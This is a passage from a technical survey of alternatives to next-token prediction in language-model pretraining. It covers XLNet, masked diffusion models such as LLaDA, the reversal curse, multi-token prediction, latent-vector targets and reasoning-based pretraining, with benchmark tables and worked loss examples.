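Rearrangement also changes what a model memorises. Von Arx and Dieudonné included book excerpts up to 128 times in the training data. The ordinary model gave a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 32 tokens of 3,279 test passages, compared with 2,230 for the model trained on rearranged text. However, the second model was slightly better at recovering parts of passages. Each copy of an excerpt was cut in different places, so this model had seen the same text in many arrangements.

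### What survives in 2026

Few developers now build a large language model around T5's, BART's or UL2's objective. Filling in the middle is still used because it only changes how data is prepared for next-token prediction. The code models StarCoder, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder used it, and so did DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. The leading closed laboratories don't publish their recipes, as *The Objective Wars* notes, so nobody outside them knows whether they use it.

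Recent code models differ mainly in how much of their training text is rearranged and when. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used a rate of 50% in its main pretraining and 10% in a later stage. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which describes Mify-Coder, found little difference between 15% and 30% and settled on 25%.

Developers have also adapted the method to models that edit whole projects. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using it in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. One version puts the gap inside a chat message, and another has the model write a patch that specifies which text to find and what to replace it with. Patches worked better, perhaps because the model had already seen many code changes in that form. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) uses the dependencies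 between parts of a program to choose what to hide, and adds written reasoning to the missing middle. The idea is that a function call resembles a step taken by a coding agent, because in both cases something outside the immediate code returns a result that the next lines have to use.

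## Predicting tokens in any order

Next-token prediction splits the probability of a text from left to right, but the chain rule holds for every order. The three tokens "The keys are" have six orders. In one of them, "are" comes first, then "keys", then "The":

p(The keys are) = p(third is "are") × p(second is "keys" | third is "are") × p(first is "The" | the rest is "keys are")

If every factor is correct, all six products are equal. But a model trained in one order can predict accurately in that order and very poorly in others. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Factorization Curse* that the reversal curse, the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B", is an example of this. The obvious remedy is to train on every order, but the nine-token sentence about the keys has 362,880 of them, so a training program has to sample.

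### XLNet

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, called their version permutation language modelling. For each text, a program draws a random order z, and the model predicts each token from the ones that come earlier in that order:

loss = −Σ ln p(token z_t | tokens z_1, …, z_t₋₁)

The words keep their original positions, and the prediction order changes only which words the model can attend to. If the order is "are", "keys", "The", the model predicts "keys" with only "are" visible, and its input shows that "are" is the third word. Over many orders, each word gets context from both sides. Each prediction also depends on the words earlier in the order, which avoids BERT's "New Francisco" problem.

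An ordinary transformer can't be trained this way. After "are", the next target might be the second word or the first, depending on the order. The input is the same in both cases, so the network would give the same probabilities, even though "keys" is a good guess for the second word and a poor one for the first. The input must therefore include the target's position without revealing the target itself.

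XLNet therefore computes two vectors at every position. The content vector includes the word, as usual. The query vector includes the position but not the word, and it draws on the content vectors of tokens earlier in the order. To predict "keys", the query vector at position two draws on the content vector of "are". To predict "The", the query vector at position one draws on the content vectors of "are" and "keys". Developers drop the query vectors after pretraining and fine-tune the rest as a normal transformer. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) describes the method as masked-word prediction with random attention masks instead of mask symbols.

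Training converged slowly when XLNet predicted every token in an order, so Yang and colleagues had it predict only about the last sixth. That is close to the 15% of tokens that BERT predicts. As a result, XLNet was barely trained to predict words from little context, as it would have to when writing a text from scratch.

XLNet beat BERT, but it also had a newer architecture, Transformer-XL, which carries information over from the previous stretch of text. An ablation on smaller models separates the two changes:

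| Model | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| BERT-style masking with Transformer-XL | 65.0 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| XLNet | 66.7 | 81.0 | 85.6 |

Most of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from the architecture, while the new objective contributed more on RACE. When Yang and colleagues scaled XLNet up and reused RoBERTa's training settings, it scored 90.6 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.4 for RoBERTa.

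### Masked diffusion

There is a simpler way to train on every order, which needs only one vector per position. For each text, a program draws a masking rate r between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, using bidirectional attention, and the loss is

loss = −(1/r) × Σ ln p(token i | visible tokens), summing over the hidden tokens i

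averaged over many texts and rates. Researchers call this masked diffusion, after image generators that learn to turn noise back into pictures. Here the noise is masking.

In the nine-token example, a masking rate of 1/9 hides one token on average and gives each hidden token a weight of 9. A rate of 2/3 hides six on average and gives each a weight of 1.5. The total weight averages nine at every rate, so lightly and heavily masked texts count equally.

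BERT's training is nearly the same, but with a fixed masking rate of 15%. It generates text poorly because it was never trained to predict tokens when most of the text is masked. A masked diffusion model trains at every rate, including those close to 1, so it can start from a text that is all masks. The 1/r weight also makes the average loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the whole text, a bound that BERT's loss doesn't provide.

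### Why masking is the same as averaging over orders

When a model predicts the words of "The keys are" in a random order, "keys" might come first, second or last. The model can use only the words earlier in that order as context for predicting it. The table shows how often each context occurs and the weight that masked diffusion gives it.

| Visible when predicting "keys" | Orders, out of six | Weight at rate r | Average over all r |
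|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | r² | 1/3 |
| "The" | 1 | r(1 − r) | 1/6 |
| "are" | 1 | r(1 − r) | 1/6 |
| "The" and "are" | 2 | (1 − r)² | 1/3 |

In the third row, for example, "keys" and "The" are hidden and "are" is visible, which has probability r × r × (1 − r). Multiplying by 1/r cancels the chance that "keys" is hidden and leaves r(1 − r), which averages 1/6 for r between 0 and 1. One order in six also puts "are" before "keys" and "The" after "keys". The columns match in every row, so the two losses are equal on average.

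*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved this for texts of any length. It also showed that the network doesn't need r as an input, because the right prediction for a hidden token depends only on the visible ones.

The link to orderings explains why the loss is an upper bound. Suppose a model gives a two-word text a probability of 0.81 in one order and 0.01 in the other, as in the earlier example of BERT's inconsistent probabilities. If it picks an order at random each time it generates text, it produces this text with probability 0.41, for a loss of 0.89. The training loss averages the two losses, 0.21 and 4.61, and comes to 2.41. The average loss is never lower than the loss of the average probability, and they are equal only when both orders give the text the same probability. Papers on diffusion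 models therefore report perplexity as an upper bound. For example, *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) reports a perplexity of at most 23.00 for a 110-million-parameter model.

### Dropping the weight

The 1/r weight makes the training loss noisy. At a rate of 0.01, each hidden token counts 100 times, so the loss varies widely depending on which few tokens are hidden. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained with plain cross-entropy on the hidden tokens, without the weight, and restored it only to measure the result. The compute needed to match a next-token model's loss fell from about 16 times that model's compute to about 14 times, making masked diffusion about 12% more efficient. The best model for a given compute budget was also smaller, so it took less compute to run.

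A model does better on the weighted loss by training on a different one. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that both losses have the same ideal model. Inputs with three masks are distinct from inputs with four, so a network with unlimited capacity could make the best prediction for each, whatever their relative weights. A real network has to compromise, but steadier training seems to matter more than using the exact weights.

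### Writing from a row of blanks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe how their model, LLaDA, writes an answer:

1. Put a row of masks after the prompt.
2. Predict every masked token at once.
3. Keep some of the predictions and mask the rest again.
4. Repeat until no masks remain.

Suppose the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", followed by four masks. The first pass might keep "are" and "the", leaving "are ___ the ___". The second pass fills both blanks independently, which brings back the "New Francisco" problem. If "on the table" and "in the drawer" are equally likely, the model writes "in the table" or "on the drawer" half the time. Filling one blank first would prevent this but would take another pass. *DiLaDiff* (2026) argues that diffusion models have not achieved the parallel writing expected of them in theory because words in natural language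 depend on one another even when much of the text is visible.

The choice of which predictions to keep has a large effect on the model's scores. In theory, the choice should be random, but Nie and colleagues got better results by keeping the most confident predictions. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, this raised the base model's score from 52.3 to 64.7 when it filled in two tokens per pass. After fine-tuning on example answers, the same rule lowered the score from 72.0 to 12.9. The fine-tuning data had padded short answers with end-of-text tokens, so the model predicted them with high confidence, and they filled its answers. Dividing the answer into blocks of 32 tokens and finishing each block before starting the next raised the score to 73.8.

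Generating text in blocks brings back some left-to-right order. Sahoo and colleagues add that keeping the most confident predictions effectively amounts to writing left to right anyway. A model that can write in any order may therefore still write mostly left to right.

Speed is the main practical reason to use this kind of model, but making fewer passes doesn't always reduce computation. A next-token model can store its calculations for earlier tokens, because later tokens never change them. With bidirectional attention, each new token can change the vectors at every position, so the standard method recomputes the whole text on each pass. Eso-LM, a variant that Sahoo and colleagues tested, can reuse stored calculations because it puts the visible tokens first and uses causal attention over the shuffled text, but its perplexity is worse.

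The standard method also cannot revise a word it has kept. Uniform-state diffusion allows revision by corrupting text with random words from the vocabulary instead of masks. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are" might become "The keys Tuesday the cabinet swim". Any word could be wrong, so the model learns to reevaluate all of them and can change a word several times while generating text. This makes it better at generating text in a few passes, although its perplexity is worse than masked diffusion's.

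Sahoo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned them on maths problems. Their uniform-state model, Duo, scored 65.8 on GSM8K, compared with 62.9 for next-token prediction, 58.8 for masked diffusion and 33.4 for Eso-LM. All four models generated one token at a time from left to right in this test, so parallel generation can't explain Duo's lead. The next-token model was clearly better on six multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks.

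### LLaDA and later models

LLaDA was the first masked diffusion model to come close to well-known language models of its size. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompts and answers. The base model scored 65.9 on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 65.4 for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. LLaDA was well ahead on GSM8K (70.7 to 53.1) and behind on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (49.8 to 57.6).

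These results show that in-context learning and following instructions don't depend on next-token prediction. They are weaker evidence about which objective is better, because the training data differed. LLaDA led by about 19 points on two Chinese benchmarks, probably because of the amount of Chinese in its corpus. Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in data explain LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses.

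Some later teams trained diffusion models from scratch, while others started from a finished next-token model and changed how it predicts. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) places Dream 7B and LLaDA2.0 in the second group. Dream started from Qwen2.5. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach to 100 billion parameters.

Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, returned to training from scratch. Their model, iLLaDA, has about the same number of parameters as LLaDA but trained on 12 trillion tokens. They compared base models on eight benchmarks, including these four:

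| Base model | Training tokens | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 65.9 | 49.7 | 70.3 | 35.4 | 51.1 |
| Dream 7B | 18 trillion, then 0.6 trillion with diffusion | 69.5 | 57.9 | 77.2 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| iLLaDA 8B | 12 trillion | 74.8 | 71.3 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (next-token) | 18 trillion | 71.9 | 63.9 | 78.9 | 56.7 | 63.3 |

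iLLaDA has the best average of the three diffusion models and roughly matches Qwen2.5, a next-token model from 2024. The versions that follow instructions are further apart, with averages of 67.1 for iLLaDA and 77.1 for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's post-training included reinforcement learning and iLLaDA's did not, which could explain much of that gap. None of this puts diffusion models level with the strongest language models of 2026, which are far ahead of Qwen2.5 7B.

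### Does training in any order cure the reversal curse?

A model trained on every order has to predict A from B as well as B from A, so it should have no trouble with reversed facts. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with pairs of made-up token sequences, each a key followed by a value. Every model trained on all the pairs and on some questions in each direction, then answered new questions. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

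| Training | Key to value | Value to key |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100 | 0 |
| Next-token prediction, with texts also reversed token by token | 100 | 0 |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21 | 22 |
| Masking at every rate | 100 | 100 |

Masking tokens at a fixed rate fails to teach a model to recall facts in either direction. If a name is longer than the span the program usually masks, part of it stays visible, so the model seldom has to recall the whole name from the other half of the fact.

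A harder test used biographies of 10,000 invented people. Next-token models scored 0% at giving a person's full name from their date of birth, while the model trained at every masking rate scored 68%. That model's score kept rising long after it had perfected the forward direction. Kitouni and colleagues also tested whether it wrongly treated every relation as working both ways, as if "Alice likes Bob" implied "Bob likes Alice", and found no such mistakes.

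The evidence from LLaDA is weaker than it first appears. Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next line or the previous one:

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA is the most balanced, mainly because it is much worse at predicting the next line. It leads Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points at predicting the previous line.

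He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffER* that LLaDA still has a reversal problem. They trained it further on 1,513 facts, all in the form "A's parent is B", and then taught it to answer one type of question about them.

| Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? (the trained type) | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |
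| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |

The two reversed questions score much lower than the trained one, but so does "Whose child is A?", which keeps the direction of the training facts and changes only the wording. Direction therefore can't explain the whole drop, and fine-tuning on a single type of question probably explains much of it. He and colleagues also blame masking that splits names, since about 27% of the wrong answers had a name only partly right. Their remedy masks whole names and adds some reversed facts, but it raised the two reversed scores by only 1 to 3 points in this test.

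The usual argument that masking cures the reversal curse also has a gap. Masking "A is B" can produce "___ is B", which trains the model to predict A when B comes after the blank. In the reversed question, "B is ___", B comes before the blank. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that nothing in the objective forces a model to apply what it learns from the first case to the second.

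Researchers trained one-layer networks on pairs such as "d" and "D", always with the lowercase letter first, and tested them with the uppercase letter first. Networks trained with masked diffusion got between 34% and 56% of the reversed cases right, depending on text length, while those trained with next-token prediction got none. The result depended heavily on how the network represented position. With ten-token texts, accuracy was 11.5% when the network added a position vector to each word, 43.1% with RoPE, the method LLaDA uses, and 99.8% with ALiBi. RoPE and ALiBi use position only to decide how much attention to pay to each word, and leave the information taken from that word unchanged. The network can therefore store "D goes with d" once and use it in either order.

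Jeon and colleagues proved this only for a single layer. When they fine-tuned LLaDA on facts in one order, the probability of the right name also rose in the reverse order, but stayed lower than in the trained order. That fits their explanation. However, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found that masked models seem to store the two directions separately, so it is unclear how much the two directions share in large networks.

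## Predicting several tokens, meanings, or the next token after reasoning

Training a model to predict words in any order changes which words it can use for each prediction. Other objectives keep the left-to-right order and change the target. The model may predict a longer stretch of the text that follows, the meaning of the next words instead of their exact form, or the next token after first writing out some reasoning.

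### Several tokens at once

Most tokens are easy to guess from the last few words. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) argue that next-token training therefore favours local patterns and gives too little weight to the few hard choices that shape the rest of a text. They propose multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict the next n tokens from every position.

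The network divides near its output. A shared trunk, which contains most of the layers, turns "The keys to the cabinet" into a vector. Each of n heads, made of one transformer layer, then uses that vector to predict a token at a different distance. The loss adds up their errors:

loss = −Σ ln p(token t+i | tokens 1 to t), summing over every position t and every distance i from 1 to n

With four heads, the targets after "cabinet" are "are", "on", "the" and "table". If the heads give them (invented) probabilities of 0.40, 0.07, 0.30 and 0.05, the losses are 0.92, 2.66, 1.20 and 3.00, for a total of 7.78. The second head has to predict "on" without access to "are", so the trunk's vector must carry some information about how the sentence continues.

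After training, developers can discard the extra heads and use the model as usual, or keep them to generate text faster. The heads draft the next few tokens, the model checks the draft in one pass, and the program keeps the tokens before the first mismatch with the model's own predictions. A seven-billion-parameter model with four heads generated code three times as fast this way, with an average of 2.5 of every three drafted tokens kept.

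Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They removed one trunk layer for each head they added, so the next-token models they compared against had the same number of parameters and the same compute budget. The small models got worse. The largest solved 12% more HumanEval problems and 17% more problems from MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. These are the first-attempt scores at seven billion parameters:

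| Training text | Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| 200 billion tokens | 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 |
| 200 billion tokens | 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| 200 billion tokens | 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 |
| 1 trillion tokens (four passes) | 1 | 40.7 | 31.7 |
| 1 trillion tokens (four passes) | 4 | 43.1 | 31.6 |

The gain was much larger for a model that read single bytes. Predicting eight bytes at once raised its MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3, probably because most bytes only finish a word that the earlier bytes have already determined.

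Results on ordinary language were mixed. After training on 200 billion tokens, predicting two tokens instead of one made no difference on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and predicting four lowered scores slightly. Both versions wrote better summaries after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the two-token model scored higher than the one-token model after 200 billion tokens but lower after 500 billion.

According to *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 was the first large-scale frontier model to use multi-token prediction in pretraining. It predicts only one extra token, in sequence. Gloeckle and colleagues' heads predict tokens independently, which brings back the "New Francisco" problem in their drafts. DeepSeek's extra module predicts "on" from the trunk's vector and the real next token, "are". This makes the two predictions consistent, but it also makes the extra one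 more like ordinary next-token prediction, because the module is given "are".

### A summary of the later text

Nobody knows in advance how far ahead the informative words are, and adding a head for every distance soon becomes impractical. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a single extra head that predicts a summary of the later text. The paper also lists Qwen-3 among the models that use multi-token prediction.

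The simpler kind of summary is an unordered list of the tokens in some later stretch of text. After "The keys to the cabinet", the ordinary head predicts "are", and the summary head should output yes for "on", "the" and "table" and no for every other token in the vocabulary. The loss is a binary cross-entropy for each token, with weights that can make "table" count more than "the".

This was enough to solve small versions of the star-graph puzzle, in which next-token training fails to find the right first step. The model got every path right on two-armed graphs with paths of six and eight nodes. Multi-token prediction couldn't solve the longer ones even with four extra heads. But many words in a list of later words are unpredictable. In another puzzle, where each text joins several unrelated groups of symbols, the list stopped helping once there were more than six groups.

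Mahajan and colleagues' main method therefore learns the summary. They train a second language model on the same text from right to left. When it has processed everything from "table" back to "on", its internal vector contains whatever helps it predict "are". The forward model's extra head learns to match that vector:

loss = next-token loss + ‖predicted vector − reverse model's vector‖²

Later details with no bearing on "are" do nothing to improve the reverse model's prediction, so they tend to drop out of the target.

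Learned summaries improved on next-token and multi-token prediction in pretraining runs with three billion parameters on 250 billion tokens and eight billion parameters on a trillion, with gains of up to 5% on maths and coding benchmarks. Every method used the same data, and none had more than one extra head. But learned summaries required more compute, because the reverse model has the same architecture as the forward one and trains on the same text, so training it takes about as much compute as training the main model. A next-token model trained with twice the compute would have been a tougher comparison, though a developer could reuse one reverse model for several runs.

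Czinczoll and colleagues compared these methods and their own, LightMTP, in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. In LightMTP, a small head predicts the model's internal vectors for the next few positions. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story, and CORE averages scores across 22 datasets. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The Countdown column shows the result for each method's best setting.

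| Training | LAMBADA | CORE | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 43.6 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Parallel heads | 42.1 | 39.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's sequential version | 35.7 | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| Learned future summaries | 44.4 | 40.3 | 34.9 |
| LightMTP | 43.2 | 40.3 | 56.1 |

Both methods that predict extra tokens did worse on the general tests, although they trained on 12% to 14% more text. They did much better on Countdown, where a bad first step can put the target out of reach. Future summaries scored from 17.7 to 47.7 on Countdown across runs, so their average is not very informative. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than any of these models, and Gloeckle and colleagues' results suggest that the disadvantages shrink as models grow.

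### Bags of tokens

Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) replaces the next-token target for part of the training run. It groups the text into bags, here of three tokens:

(The keys to) (the cabinet are) (on the table)

The program averages the three token vectors in each bag, so the transformer processes three positions instead of nine. From the first bag, the transformer predicts which tokens are in the second, ignoring their order. The loss is the average cross-entropy over those three tokens. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the best possible prediction gives each token one third, for a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

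A model trained only on bags produces noise, so training switches to ordinary next-token prediction after the first 20% to 40% of the steps. The loss jumps at the switch and recovers within a few thousand steps. The table shows training runs for models with three billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely ending for a short passage.

| Training | Tokens | GPU-hours | Loss | HellaSwag |
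|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 | 57.6 |
| Bags of six, then next token | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 | 62.4 |
| Next token only | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 | 62.3 |
| Next token only | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 | 63.9 |

Training on bags of tokens works better than next-token training for the same amount of compute, but worse for the same amount of text. In Nous Research's largest test, a ten-billion-parameter model that uses about one billion parameters for each token reached a slightly lower loss than its next-token counterpart in 39% of the GPU time, but used 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.05 trillion. Developers who are running out of good text would therefore be better off without this method, though Nous Research suggests they could keep the bag targets and drop the averaged inputs. It has not compared that variant with multi-token prediction.

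### When "put" counts as wrong

Suppose a text contains the words "this sticker can be placed here". A model that gives "placed" a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 1.61 on that word, whether its most probable alternatives are "put" and "attached" or "eaten" and "Tuesday". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, object that this loss treats different ways of expressing the same meaning as mutually exclusive.

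The objection is easy to overstate, because cross-entropy pulls a model towards the frequencies in its corpus and so doesn't teach it that "put" is wrong. But a single example doesn't show that "put" was close to the correct answer.

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani replace the single target with a concept set, a list of words that would fit the same place with the same meaning. For each noun, verb or adjective that is a single token, a program takes the model's 100 likeliest tokens. It keeps those whose vectors are close to the original word's, or asks a chat version of the model to pick the synonyms. The concept loss is

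loss = −ln Σ p(word), summing over the words in the set

If the model assigns "placed" a probability of 0.20, "put" 0.15, "attached" 0.10 and "stuck" 0.05, the probabilities sum to 0.50, and the loss falls from 1.61 for "placed" alone to 0.69 for the four words together. Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one in any proportion.

In small experiments, nine pretrained models with one to eight billion parameters were trained further on about two million tokens. The resulting vectors agreed better with human judgements of sentence similarity. Scores rose on science and factual questions but not on commonsense ones. Perplexity improved on the nouns, verbs and adjectives but got slightly worse overall.

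Using random words in place of synonyms gave worse results, so the benefit didn't come from making the target less precise. Ordinary training on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in also did worse, both with the same number of steps and with five times as many, even though the copies contain the same information about synonyms. Iyer, Somani and colleagues' earlier *Beyond Tokens* (2026) grouped words such as "mom", "mommy" and "mother" into one concept. Some of its groups came from WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by people, so it relied partly on human labelling.

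### Vectors as targets, and how they collapse

A latent target is a vector that stands for the meaning of some text. The model predicts the vector instead of, or as well as, the tokens. This avoids listing synonyms, but the vector often comes from the network in training, which creates a new problem. Say the loss is

loss = 1 − cos(predicted vector, target vector)

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. A network that gives every piece of text the same vector gets a perfect score and has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Word2vec would have a similar trivial solution without its random pairs. Token targets don't collapse, because training cannot change the text.

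One way to prevent collapse is to take the target from a network that is no longer changing, as future summaries do with the reverse model. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a trained model's internal vectors into a small number of active features. Its method, CoCoMix, trains a new model to predict these "continuous concepts" and inserts the predictions among the new model's own vectors. CoCoMix needed less text than next-token prediction to reach the same performance. It also outperformed distillation, in which a model learns from another model's predictions. The comparison with distillation is more relevant because both methods use an already trained model.

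Next implicit token prediction takes its targets from the network being trained, so it needs no second model. After "The keys to the cabinet", the network predicts "are" as usual, and a small extra head predicts the vector that one of the network's early layers will compute for "are". That vector depends on the preceding words, so "bank" has different targets after "the river" and "the savings". *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stop-gradient to prevent collapse, in which all the vectors become alike. Backpropagation treats the target as a constant, so the extra loss moves only the prediction. The next-token loss also helps, because a network whose vectors were all alike could not predict different words.

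The target also has to come from a future token. When the NITP experiments used the current token's early vector instead, the extra loss fell to about 0.03, but the average score on five benchmarks was 18.8, compared with 21.1 for ordinary training and 23.6 with the future target. A network can match the current token's vector by passing it up through the layers, without predicting anything.

The team trained models with up to nine billion parameters from scratch, using the same number of tokens for both methods and about 2% more compute for NITP. In the nine-billion-parameter model, which uses about one billion parameters for each token, NITP raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 40.3 to 42.9. The largest gains were on C3, a reading-comprehension test, from 56.7 to 63.0, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 15.3 to 21.0. Averages rose at all six model sizes. Because NITP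 adds so little compute, this comparison is cleaner than the one for future summaries.

LightMTP also uses a stop-gradient. To prevent collapse more directly, Czinczoll and colleagues tried penalising vectors that resemble one another. With the penalty, the model's vectors contained more information about later tokens, but its next-token predictions got worse. The next-token loss seems to keep the vectors distinct enough without the penalty.

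### Next Concept Prediction

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposed predicting one vector for several tokens at a time. The largest test so far is an 8.9-billion-parameter model described in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026). The first half of the model's main layers turns tokens into vectors, which are then averaged in groups of four. "The keys to the" becomes one "concept" and "cabinet are on the" becomes the next, although the boundaries between groups depend only on token count, not on meaning.

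A separate module predicts the next concept from the earlier ones, and the remaining layers use that prediction to help choose the next tokens. The predicted vector must be a blend of entries from learned lists called codebooks. Each concept is built from one entry from each of 32 codebooks of 128 entries, which allows about 10^67 combinations. One loss moves the codebook entries towards the concepts and another moves the predictions towards them, while stop-gradients prevent either loss from moving the concepts.

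The team trained this model on 5.73 trillion tokens, the same data as OLMo-3-7B, an open next-token model. It reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens, and its average benchmark score was 49.0, compared with OLMo's 46.6. After a second stage of training, its lead shrank to 0.6 points (57.6 against 57.0), and it was worse than OLMo at code.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the objective, because the new model also has more parameters, extra connections between layers and a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Shorter runs of 200 billion tokens are more informative because they all used the same training recipe. In these runs, the new model beat a next-token model with the same compute and came close to one with the same number of parameters, which needed about 18% more compute. Adding the module, the extra connections and the concept loss one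 at a time lowered the loss at each step. So the new target contributes, but a good part of the improvement comes from the architecture. The weights are public, making this one of the few latent-target language models of its size that outsiders can test.

### LeCun's case for predicting vectors

Yann LeCun argued for latent targets in 2022 on the grounds that a model that has to reconstruct its input exactly uses capacity on irrelevant or unpredictable details. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network encodes the visible part of the input, and a predictor estimates the vector that a second network gives the hidden part. The approach has worked well for images and video. The argument seems weaker for text, because a writer has already left out most of the detail that a camera would record, but text still contains some details of this kind, such as the choice between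 "placed" and "put".

*Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) tested the idea on a BERT-style encoder. One model was trained only to predict masked words, while the other also predicted vectors for hidden blocks of text. The target vectors were computed using a slowly moving average of the model's own past parameters, which is another guard against collapse because the targets can't quickly follow the predictions.

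The second model's vectors were more spread out and held less information about exact words, as one would expect from LeCun's argument. Its accuracy was close to the masked-word model's. With the encoders frozen, it scored 50.8 on MNLI, and the masked-word model scored 51.4. On judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, it scored 63.1 and the masked-word model 59.8.

Both encoders were weak. They were trained for only three passes over a modest amount of Wikipedia text, and guessing on MNLI would score about 33. The way the method combines its two losses is also flawed. Training sets their relative weight, and the easiest way to lower a weighted average is to put more weight on whichever loss is already smaller. That is probably the vector loss, which can't exceed 2, while guessing among 30,522 tokens gives a token loss of about 10. The experiment shows that latent targets change an encoder's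 vectors, but it doesn't show whether a well-trained encoder would benefit.

### Reasoning before the next token

Developers often use reinforcement learning in post-training, rewarding a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Ordinary text can also supply such problems, because every token has a known answer. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model write its reasoning and then guess what comes next. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training raises the probability of the attempts that did better than average.

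The experiment started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The training text was 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions, and a smaller model filtered out the tokens that were easy to predict. The table shows the percentage of next tokens each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Easier tokens | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
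| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After reinforcement, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Reasoning first did not help before the training, but afterwards it scored 3 to 4 points higher than direct prediction. That is a small gain for writing a whole chain of reasoning before predicting a single token, and Dong and colleagues did not compare it with a next-token model given the same compute. Their comparison with continued next-token training on the same maths text is also weak. That training lowered the starting model's score on a set of reasoning problems from 51.2 to 10.7, while reinforcement learning raised it to 56.3, but the drop mostly suggests that training on plain solutions disrupts a model that has learned to reason at length.

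Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the all-or-nothing reward with a measure of how much the reasoning helped:

reward = ln p(real token | earlier text, reasoning) − ln p(real token | earlier text)

Suppose "are" has a probability of 0.40 after "The keys to the cabinet". If the model first writes that the subject is the plural "keys" and the probability rises to 0.60, the reward is 0.41, the natural log of 0.60/0.40. If it writes that the subject is "cabinet" and the probability falls to 0.20, the reward is −0.69. The probability without reasoning, 0.40 here, comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model. This phase trains the model only through its reasoning tokens, with no ordinary next-token loss. Because each position takes up to 16 attempts of as many as 2,048 tokens, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained on one random position per document.

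Two tests on Qwen3-1.7B, after its normal pretraining, compared RLP with other methods at equal compute. In the first, RLP averaged 43.4 on maths and science benchmarks after training on 170 million tokens of input, while ordinary training on 6 billion tokens averaged 38.0. In the second, RLP scored 42.9 and Dong and colleagues' method scored 35.7, although their method was designed for a model that could already reason.

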